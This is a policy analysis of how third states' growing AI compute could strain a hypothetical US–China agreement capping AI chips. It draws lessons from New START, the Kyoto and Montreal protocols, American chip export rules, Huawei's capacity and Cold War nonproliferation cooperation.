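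DiNanno called China's build-up "the crux of the problem" and said China was on track to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. He also complained that New START did not cover Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons or new systems such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia had barred American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Those problems would have justified seeking a better treaty, but they do not fully explain why Washington refused to keep the existing limits for one more year. DiNanno did not accuse Russia of exceeding the limits, and he said it would be irresponsible to extend them without accounting for China.

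A thousand Chinese warheads would be fewer than the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States, but American officials worry about having to deter China and Russia together. Russian officials similarly count the weapons of America's allies alongside its own. In October the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks with Washington could not ignore British and French weapons (RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026), "Peskov answers a question about US–Russian dialogue on strategic stability"). On 4 December Alexei Meshkov, a senior member of Russia's upper house, said that future reductions should take account of the West's combined arsenal (Vesti's *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии* (2026), "Federation Council points to growth of French and British nuclear arsenals").

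If New START's limits had stayed in place, the two governments could have added up the forces in 2030 as follows:

| Government doing the sum | Its own limit | Forces it counts on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,550 | 1,550 Russian and 1,000 Chinese, or 2,550 |
| Russia | 1,550 | 1,550 American and about 515 British and French, or 2,065 |

The British and French figure is a 2025 estimate that includes some warheads not ready for use. Even so, each government could conclude from the same equal limits that it was outnumbered.

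### What has replaced it

No treaty or negotiation has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months, which would have ended in August. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that Washington was still not negotiating with either Russia or China.

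The closest thing to a successor is a promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which Trump, Xi and Putin announced when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has one sentence on the subject. It sets no timetable, and the three leaders announced no arms-control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

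The United States, Russia and China do not yet agree on who should negotiate. Two days before the summit, Peskov said that arms control was first of all a matter for Russia and the United States, as the two largest nuclear powers, RIA Novosti reported. China has traditionally held that those two must first make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not demand cuts in his published remarks at the summit, which may be a sign of flexibility.

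China's answer to Trump suggests that a rising state invited to join an AI agreement might ask the existing parties to switch off some of their AI chips first. A state with a million H100-equivalents has little reason to stop there while the parties keep ten times as many.

### Allied data centres as a reserve

Moscow counted British and French missiles because they could hit Soviet cities, whatever London and Paris intended. Chinese officials planning for an AI agreement would likewise have to consider what a data centre in a US-allied country could do if its owner's intentions changed. They would have better grounds for calling Stargate UAE an American reserve than Soviet negotiators had for saying the same of the British and French missiles, because Washington decides which companies may receive the site's chips and OpenAI, an American company, is due to use them.

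European sites vary much more. Nscale's site near London is for Microsoft, but Germany's JUPITER serves researchers, and Mistral trains its own models. If China counted them all in the American total, the United States would presumably reply, as it did about France, that it does not control them and that their governments have signed no agreement.

The size of the limits would affect how hard China pressed the point. British and French warheads equalled about 5 percent of the Soviet long-range force in the 1980s. They now equal a third of New START's limit, mainly because the two larger powers cut their own forces. Bohlen and colleagues expected in 2012 that further cuts would eventually require limits on other countries too. Similarly, the 2.02 million H100-equivalents planned for Stargate UAE would be 4 percent of an American cap of 50 million but 20 percent of a cap of 10 million. China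 could overlook the campus under the looser cap, much as Gorbachev overlooked the French submarines, but probably not under the tighter one.

Large stocks of chips could therefore serve as insurance against a third state, though they would also shorten each party's breakout time.

The United States also worries that a data centre in the Gulf or Europe could sell computing time to a Chinese developer working through another company. This worry had no close parallel in the missile talks, since Washington did not expect Britain to fire its missiles on Moscow's behalf. Beijing could see a data centre as an American reserve, while Washington could see the same site as a way for China to get around its cap. Both governments would then want reliable records of who was using the machines, which gives them a common reason to seek inspections in the host country.

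### When one party feels the growth more

A third state's growth can also divide the parties over whether their limits are still fair. Suppose an agreement caps the United States at 10 million H100-equivalents and China at 5 million, and India, which is outside the agreement, reaches 1 million. If Beijing regards India as an American partner, it counts 11 million chips against its own 5 million and asks for another 500,000 to restore the original two-to-one ratio. Washington does not control India's chips, so to American officials China seems to be asking for a 10 percent increase while offering nothing in return.

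If Russia built the million chips instead, American officials would be the ones to complain. They might add Russia's chips to China's and count 6 million against their own 10 million. They would then need another 2 million to restore the ratio.

Geography was not a reliable guide to which party would object. Most of China's medium-range missiles could reach parts of Russia but not the American mainland, yet it was Washington that cited them in 2018. Relations between governments mattered more, and those can change while an agreement is in force. For instance, the Emirates might move closer to China, and India's relations with Washington might worsen.

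The terms for ending an agreement determine how the more worried party can leave it. The 1987 treaty had no end date, so to leave it the United States had to give formal notice and defend its reasons. New START had an end date, so the United States could let it expire without proving any wrongdoing by Russia. A short-term AI agreement would let a dissatisfied party leave just as easily, but a permanent one might hold both parties to limits that no longer made sense.

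If a treaty has no exit clause, Finke suggests that an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which lets a party leave under international law. But the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and governments that negotiated while the Abu Dhabi campus was under construction could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. They would do better to copy the clause in SALT I, which let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. They could name a third state's advance as such an event and shorten the notice.

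### Where chips differ from missiles

Nearly every AI chip has civilian customers, while missiles have none. The closest parallel from the 1980s is aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to limit these aircraft, but the United States refused because it needed them for conventional war. A separate group of experts met weekly for more than a year to agree on data about them but reached only preliminary conclusions, and the final treaty left the aircraft out. An AI agreement could not leave out chips that also serve civilian customers, because a party could use the same chips for a forbidden training run.

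A new French submarine changed the nuclear balance slightly, but nobody expected France to overtake the Soviet Union. If a US–China agreement froze frontier AI development, however, a third state might pass both countries with one successful training run, even if it had far fewer chips than either. Counting its chips towards one party's total would not prevent that.

The largest difference is who makes the equipment. France and China built their own missiles, so neither superpower could limit those forces by refusing to sell. The Emirates and India import their advanced chips, which gives the parties to a US–China agreement more influence over them than the United States had over France. This dependence also weakens any American claim that allied compute is independent, since the United States decides each licence or exemption for advanced chips.

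Britain was the exception in the missile talks because it bought submarine missiles from the United States. SALT II, signed in 1979, forbade the two superpowers to get around its limits through other countries. Washington told its NATO allies that this would not stop existing cooperation, and in 1980 it agreed to sell Britain the more advanced Trident missile. In AI talks with the United States, China would probably ask for a similar rule on chips. The two governments would then have to agree in advance whether another shipment to Abu Dhabi was ordinary trade or a way around the American cap.

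## The Kyoto and Montreal protocols and fast-growing countries

Unlike the naval and missile treaties, which bound a handful of rivals, the Kyoto and Montreal protocols were open to every country. Their negotiators therefore had to decide what to ask of developing countries whose industries were small but growing fast. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, set no limits for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries later deadlines and restricted trade with states that stayed out. From 1990 it also helped developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. China and India both joined and eventually gave up the main ozone-destroying chemicals.

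### Kyoto's exemption

Under Kyoto, 37 industrialised countries and the European Community promised to cut their emissions to an average of just over 5 percent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012, according to UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol 10th Anniversary*. Governments had agreed in 1995 to exempt developing countries from new commitments, partly because rich countries had produced most of the emissions until then. In 2007, a decade after Kyoto, China still emitted about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with 19 in the United States, according to *Global CO2 emissions* from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency.

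American senators rejected the exemption for developing countries months before the Kyoto conference. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. Senators expected developing countries to emit more than the United States and other OECD members as early as 2015. The resolution passed 95 to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). It was not binding, but ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and President Bill Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to it.

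His successor, George W. Bush, rejected it outright. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), Bush objected that Kyoto exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would harm the American economy. Countries without targets did have roughly 80 percent of the world's population, but in 1990 they had produced only about 30 percent of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

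That changed quickly. China's emissions were 2 percent below America's in 2005 and 8 percent above them in 2006, according to PBL's *China now no. 1 in CO2 emissions; USA in second position*. The world's largest emitter was therefore a country without a limit two years before anyone's limits took effect. The table uses figures from IEA (2015), the International Energy Agency, for carbon dioxide from burning fuel:

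| Countries | 1990 (million tonnes) | 2013 (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto parties with limits | 8,270 | 6,874 | −17% |
| United States | 4,803 | 5,120 | +7% |
| Canada | 419 | 536 | +28% |
| China | 2,217 | 9,023 | +307% |
| Other developing regions | 3,942 | 9,007 | +128% |
| World, including shipping and aviation | 20,623 | 32,190 | +56% |

The increase in China's emissions was almost five times the combined reduction by all the parties with limits. Nearly all of that reduction came from former communist countries, whose industries had collapsed in the 1990s. Western Europe's emissions also fell, but those of Japan, Australia and New Zealand rose by almost as much.

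Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment* that all 36 countries that took part fully had nevertheless complied, although nine had to use credits or allowances from elsewhere. Together they beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. About 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", the spare allowances that countries such as Russia received because negotiators set their targets relative to 1990 emissions, before their economies collapsed.

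According to the environmental group AirClim, countries with limits in Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020, did even better, ending it with emissions 28 percent below 1990 levels. But these countries had produced only 11 percent of the world's emissions in 2012, while participants in the first period had produced 38 percent in 1997. An AI agreement could likewise matter less over time if the United States and China kept to their caps while most new data centres were built elsewhere.

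### Canada's withdrawal

Canada ratified Kyoto and then withdrew. When Environment Minister Peter Kent announced the withdrawal in December 2011, he said the treaty could not work because it "does not cover the world's largest two emitters," according to DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011). Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reports that he also put the cost of meeting Canada's obligations at $13.6 billion.

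Cost was probably the stronger motive. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 percent above it, according to figures compiled in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Kent told Parliament that the government had been saying since 2006 that it would not implement the treaty (IISD, 2011). The growth of countries without emissions limits gave Canada a respectable reason to leave a treaty it was already breaking. A party that was breaking an AI agreement could cite a third state's data centres as a reason to leave in the same way.

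### Leakage

*Leakage* is the movement of a limited activity to places without limits. If only some countries restrict emissions, steel and cement makers elsewhere gain an advantage and expand. Leakage can also work through prices, because countries that burn less oil make it cheaper for everyone else. Economists express it as a rate:

leakage rate = increase outside the limits that the limits caused ÷ reduction inside them

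If a treaty removes 100 million tonnes from its members' emissions and causes an extra 20 million elsewhere, the leakage rate is 20 percent.

It is hard to establish how much of the increase a treaty caused. *Global Carbon Budget 2013* (Le Quéré, Peters and colleagues, 2013) counted the emissions from making traded goods and found that the growth in industrialised countries' net imports of these emissions had more than cancelled their reductions. But those countries included the United States, which had no limit in force, and many factories would have moved to China anyway for its cheaper labour. The result therefore overstates what Kyoto caused. Shishlov and colleagues did not measure leakage.

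Fear of leakage had clearer effects. Barrett lists it among the reasons the United States stayed out of Kyoto. Canada and Japan then worried about losing industry to the United States, and insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. The US absence thus weakened the limits on the countries that remained.

In an AI agreement, leakage could mean developers renting machines in Abu Dhabi, researchers taking jobs in India, or manufacturers selling abroad the chips that a cap had kept out of the parties' data centres. If a cap removed a million H100-equivalents from the parties' territory and caused 600,000 more to appear elsewhere, the leakage rate would be 60 percent. A climate treaty with that rate would be disappointing but still worthwhile, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. With compute, the harm depends on who gets the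 chips. The 600,000 might matter little if they were spread over twenty countries, but on one campus they could complete a training run at the 2026 level in about 63 days. An agreement could therefore reduce the world's total compute and still leave the parties less safe.

### Montreal's terms for members and outsiders

The Montreal Protocol first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay its reductions by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. This limit was generous because China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, around half of world use at the time.

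Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*. Members had to stop buying CFCs and halons from outsiders in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from outsiders. Finally, they had to consider banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

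A government could avoid the trade restrictions without signing the treaty. If it followed the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it, the members could agree to trade with it as usual.

### What moved China and India

In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano reconstructed China's decision to join the Montreal Protocol partly from interviews with officials. The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs. The chemical ministry feared that some new factories would have to close. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the protocol's trade restrictions would otherwise shut Chinese refrigerators out of members' markets. China also imported 40 percent of the CFCs it used in 1991, and members would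 soon have to stop supplying non-members.

The ministries agreed not to join the treaty until it guaranteed financial and technical help. China proposed an international fund in 1989 and lobbied for it with India, which also expected its CFC production to grow. Both argued that the countries that had caused most of the damage should pay most of the cost of fixing it. In June 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China ratified in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

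Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the dominant incentive for China, and the timing supports them, since the trade restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987 and had not persuaded either country to join. Barrett, writing about treaties in general, puts more weight on enforcement and argues that members must penalize countries that stay out. He gives an example from trade law, in which the European Union threatened tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and the United States lifted its steel tariffs in 2003 before the EU had to impose them.

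The two explanations fit together. The restrictions made staying out expensive enough that a fairly small payment could persuade China and India to join. Without the restrictions, a larger payment might have encouraged them to keep holding out for more.

Cheap substitutes also mattered, as China's behaviour after 1991 showed. In 1992 the members extended the treaty to methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely and had no proven way to replace. China stayed out of that amendment for about a decade, although it risked losing aid for testing alternatives. The fund and the principle of restricting trade with outsiders had not changed, but methyl bromide was more expensive to give up than the chemicals covered earlier.

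Montreal's separate category for developing countries was also a temporary advantage, unlike the permanently lower rank that India had refused in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Terms that could carry over to compute

The Montreal Protocol's exemption for countries that comply without joining may be its most useful feature. India might refuse on principle to join a US–China agreement but still accept inspections and keep its training runs below the frontier. The parties could then give it the same access to chips and AI services as a member, without asking it to endorse a treaty it had not negotiated.

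Restrictions on sales to other outsiders would be easier to enforce than restrictions on purchases from them. In principle, American companies know who rents their machines or pays for their models. But a customs officer cannot tell whether a foreign company used a forbidden model to write its software or design its products, much as nobody could tell which electronics factories had used CFCs for cleaning.

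The threat would also need to be credible, and Barrett warns that severe trade restrictions may not be. If Washington cut off AI services to all of Europe, American companies would lose some of their best customers, so European governments might doubt the threat. A narrower penalty, such as refusing service only to the company that had built a forbidden model, would cost American companies less.

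The parties could offer members access to the AI models the parties already have. A state that can use the best existing models cheaply has less reason to build its own, and the parties can withdraw access provided over the internet. However, members could train their own models on the answers these models give. In the earlier extension of Gan's model, doubling a third state's rate of copying cut its catch-up time by 19 months, so the parties would have to detect and block large-scale copying.

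Payments for leaving chips switched off would have to be much larger than those made under the Montreal Protocol. At Abu Dhabi's cost per megawatt, the Montreal fund's $240 million would buy a data centre of about 6 megawatts. The fund's rules are more helpful than the amount it paid, and payments for unused chips would need similar ones. The fund refused to pay to convert factories built after July 1995, so companies could not profit by building new factories and then being paid to convert them. In the late 1990s it also began to fund whole Chinese industries year by year, releasing money only if China met its annual targets.

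Yearly payments are also risky for the recipient. Chinese officials feared that rich countries would lose interest once developing countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, and the protocol's fund was nearly $10 million short in December 1994. For the same reason, a third state asked to give up a data centre would want some of the benefits in advance.

### Where ozone and AI differ

Refrigerators work about as well with substitutes for CFCs, but a more capable AI system has no comparable substitute, because the capability that makes it valuable is also what the parties fear. Access to existing models is the closest alternative, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted military independence or a lead of its own.

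Ozone-depleting chemicals also caused harm slowly. China produced 34 percent of the world's total in 1997 without undoing the Montreal Protocol, because other countries' cuts still reduced the damage. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The rise went undetected for about six years, but emissions then fell again and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly. A third state with the full Abu Dhabi campus could complete a frontier training run in 19 days, and other countries' restraint would not offset it.

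Finke draws a related lesson from the ozone treaties. Governments began in 1985 with a convention that committed them to research and cooperation, and added binding limits only two years later. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for this sequence, so an agreement should impose limits at once and decide later when to relax them.

Grace periods are especially risky when countries grow quickly. During China's ten-year grace period under the Montreal Protocol, its production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew, and it went from importing them to exporting them. A state that began with 100,000 H100-equivalents and grew by a factor of 2.6 a year would reach 420,000 in only 18 months, enough to finish a training run at the 2026 level in 90 days. Even a two-year delay would therefore be too long unless it came with a firm ceiling.

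A per-person ceiling like the Montreal Protocol's would not work for compute. An American cap of 10 million H100-equivalents is about one for every 34 people, and the same ratio would allow India about 43 million. A ratio low enough to keep India below 420,000 would leave the Emirates with about 3,000. The ceiling would have to be a fixed number of chips for each state. India would probably consider that unfair, since it has more than a hundred times as many people as the Emirates. The parties could instead apply the limit on training runs to everyone immediately and use the grace period for other duties, such as building an inspection system or moving existing chips to approved sites.

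## Controlling third states through the supply of chips

The United States and China could cap a third state's compute without its agreement, because very few countries can make advanced AI chips. If suppliers refused large orders, the two countries would have less reason to fear that someone else would overtake them while they held back. But China makes AI chips too, so a customer that the United States turned away could try to buy from China instead.

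AI chips come from fewer companies than nuclear equipment does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory. Most third states can therefore add compute only as fast as these companies and the governments that license their exports allow.

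### American chip policy since 2025

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended licensing requirements to the whole world in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could import almost no advanced chips. Most other countries, apart from 18 close allies, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with higher limits for approved companies.

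With 50,000 H100s, a training run at the 2026 level would take about two years. A country that stayed within its quota could have served many customers, but it would have struggled to train frontier models. The framework also controlled exports of the *weights* of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model.

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The research company Kharon reported officials' complaint that the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Officials promised a replacement, but for the next year and a half the administration mostly relied on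 individual licences and deals with governments, such as those in the Gulf.

Washington also loosened its rules for China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, an improved H100. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. Sellers must also show that the orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

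The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that loophole to a 2009 official opinion, which held that selling computing time was not an export.

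Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule measures compute in *total processing performance*, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. A training run at the 2026 level would take 760 H100s more than a century, so the rule applies to far smaller projects than a limit on frontier AI would need to cover.

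Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on to China. Together with the July exemption for the Emirates, it leaves buyers in the following positions:

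| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced American chips in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Company with a Chinese parent, in any country | Yes |
| Data centre renting more than about 760 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies | Yes, in any country |
| Local company in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Yes |
| American company in those five countries | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
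| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Emirati government | No |
| Indian or most European companies | Generally no, unless they serve Chinese customers above the threshold |

American policy has moved from limiting nearly everyone to limiting China and the countries through which chips might reach it. An Indian company that wanted two million H100-equivalents for its own models would face no American quota. The November rule also formally removed most of the 2025 framework, including its control on model weights. To slow third states during a freeze, the United States would have to bring back much of what it has just repealed.

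The United States has kept the legal means to restrict the supply of chips to third states. The *foreign direct product rule* lets it control chips made abroad with American technology, and the November rule preserves that worldwide reach. Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from shipping AI chips to a third state, even if no American company took part in the sale.

### Whether Huawei could fill a refused order

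China's leading AI chip designer is Huawei, which sells a line called Ascend. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer and slower chips. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, mainly because export controls keep the best manufacturing equipment out of China.

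Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up 86 percent from a year earlier. This figure is from the market research firm IDC, as cited on an investor's page, AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), so it is less reliable than an official count. The speed of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's is also uncertain, but it can be roughly estimated from Huawei's recent bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 2,008 chips on offer would have roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. If that means 400 processors, each equal to 2.5 H100s, a Huawei chip has about half the capability of an H100.

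At that ratio and the rate of early 2026, Huawei makes about 570,000 H100-equivalents a year. The table compares this with several possible orders:

| Order | H100-equivalents | Huawei chips needed | Time at Huawei's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's offer to Egypt | 1,000 | 2,008 | Less than a day |
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 253,000 | 506,000 | 5 months |
| Enough for a 2026-level training run in 90 days | 420,000 | 840,000 | 9 months |
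| All of Stargate UAE | 2.02 million | 4.04 million | 3.5 years |

China could therefore supply a small program that Washington had refused, but not a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's. Even the 90-day cluster would take most of a year's chips away from Chinese developers, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie 2026) reports that Huawei admits it cannot meet existing demand. But if China promised in an agreement to stop adding chips at home, Huawei could export its whole output.

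Huawei has had little success selling AI chips abroad. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but by August 2026 it had no confirmed sale, according to Stan. In September the Malaysian government was considering Huawei's 910C chip for a national AI project worth about $494 million, although American officials had warned that using the chip anywhere could break US export rules. Stan (2026), relaying Bloomberg in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that nothing had been signed and that the number of chips was unclear. Two months later Washington made American chips harder for Malaysian companies to buy, which must have made Huawei's more attractive.

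Huawei was reportedly preparing to launch its Ascend AI chips in South Korea in late 2026 (Chen, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, 2026) and considering deploying them in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

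Foreign customers can also rent Huawei's chips without importing any. On 30 November Huawei began renting clusters of its newer Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, and it says the system can sustain a training run for 40 days (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)). A limit on exports alone would not cover this service. But Huawei can withdraw rented chips more easily than sold ones, because it can close a customer's account.

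### When two suppliers compete for a client

Because the US and China both wanted to supply Egypt, it may end up with far more compute than if only Huawei had bid. After learning of Huawei's bid, the US State Department tried to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Xi visited Cairo on 1 September, and soon afterwards Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). At Abu Dhabi's price of $38 million per megawatt, $1 billion would equip only about 26 megawatts, but those would still hold some 33,000 H100-equivalents, about 33 times what Huawei had offered.

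An example shows when two suppliers would hold back instead. Suppose a supplier gains 3 points in profit and influence by winning a third state as a client, but each supplier loses 4 points in security from the state's new compute, whoever sold it. If both bid, each has an even chance of winning.

| | China refuses to sell | China offers to sell |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refuses to sell** | Both score 0 | United States −4, China −1 |
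| **United States offers to sell** | United States −1, China −4 | Both score −2.5 |

Both suppliers do best if both refuse. But if one expects the other to sell, it should bid too, since it would lose 2.5 points by bidding and 4 by refusing. With these numbers, each should refuse only if it thinks the other is less than 40 percent likely to sell. If the client were worth 5 points instead of 3, a supplier would gain by selling even if it were sure the other would refuse, and the joint limit would fail without some penalty for breaking it.

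The two suppliers may also disagree about the harm. The United States might put the harm from a campus in the Emirates at only 2 points, because American companies would use it. It would then sell the chips regardless of what China did. China might judge a campus in Pakistan the same way. The two would most easily agree on a joint limit for states that neither trusts, but those states do not have the largest data centres.

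For now, the United States could refuse the largest chip orders without China's cooperation, since China cannot fill them. American negotiators might therefore see little reason to make concessions in return for Chinese restraint. Chinese negotiators would be giving up a small export business in return for Washington's promise to give up a very large one, and they would want proof that Washington had kept it.

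### How the superpowers restrained nuclear buyers

The nuclear trade gave Washington and Moscow a similar problem. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe describes an intensely competitive market that emerged in the 1950s, in which suppliers offered technology that could help buyers make weapons. This market played a key part in India's nuclear program, and by the 1970s other countries seemed likely to follow India.

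In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers worked together to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Their theory combines two explanations that scholars usually treat as rivals. In one, the superpowers run a cartel and force other states to go without the weapons. In the other, most states give them up voluntarily in a grand bargain that offers something in return. Coe and Vaynman think widespread restraint needs both, because the superpowers have to coerce a few states, and this is practical only if most of the others comply willingly.

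They support this with the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. In a well-known case of such cooperation, the Soviet Union told Washington in August 1977 that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test. American satellites confirmed it, Western governments applied pressure, and South Africa abandoned the site.

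Washington and Moscow did not have to trust each other in general to collude, but they had already seen what happened when other states acquired the bomb. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to this early experience and to the trouble that new nuclear states caused inside the superpowers' own alliances. The United States and China have had no such experience with AI. No friendly third state has yet used a frontier model against its patron's wishes, and American officials still treat Gulf data centres as an asset. The two governments might therefore begin to cooperate only after a third state had frightened them both, by which time it would have its chips. Relations have also worsened since the Cold War arrangements took shape, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power rivalry is eroding even the nuclear regime.

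### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which is closer to the grand bargain. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if a new International AI Agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Without this condition, a country with large clusters and no rules could become a haven for developers avoiding limits elsewhere. Suppliers would first give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Auditors would then track chips as they changed owners and make random checks. Later, chips would have security features built into the hardware.

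The scheme would let any country qualify, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its fixed cut-off date, and it would give most countries the access to chips they want. Belfield admits that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier models with far less compute or across scattered sites.

Certification would not be enough to keep the frontier frozen, because it governs how a country uses its chips and not how many it has. A certified country could accumulate a large stock, and if its government later expelled the inspectors, it could use that stock for a frontier training run. The parties would also need to limit the number of chips, which would bring back some of the resentment that certification was meant to avoid. China might also object that Belfield builds the scheme on American export controls aimed largely at China.

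### Where unsold chips would go

A badly designed agreement could speed up AI development in third states. If the United States and China agreed to add no more chips to their own data centres without limiting sales to other countries, the chip factories would keep running and their owners would look for new customers.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. If that stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, factories would have to supply at least 32 million more. Assume that American and Chinese companies would have bought 80 percent of them, or 25.6 million, and buyers elsewhere the remaining 6.4 million. After the freeze, the 25.6 million chips need other buyers. The table shows what happens if third states take a given share of them:

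| Share of unsold chips that third states take | Extra H100-equivalents | Increase in third states' purchases | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 256,000 | 4% | 0.2 GW |
| 5% | 1.28 million | 20% | 1 GW |
| 10% | 2.56 million | 40% | 2 GW |
| 25% | 6.4 million | 100% | 5 GW |

Even 10 percent, or 2.56 million H100-equivalents, would exceed Stargate UAE. Divided evenly among twenty countries, that would give each one 128,000, enough to complete a 2026-level training run in about ten months.

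Lower prices would help third states buy chips. Nvidia's gross margin has recently been about 75 percent, so it could halve its prices and still sell each chip for more than it costs to make. If chips and servers account for two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, halving their price would cut the total by a third, and a government with a fixed budget could build one and a half times as much.

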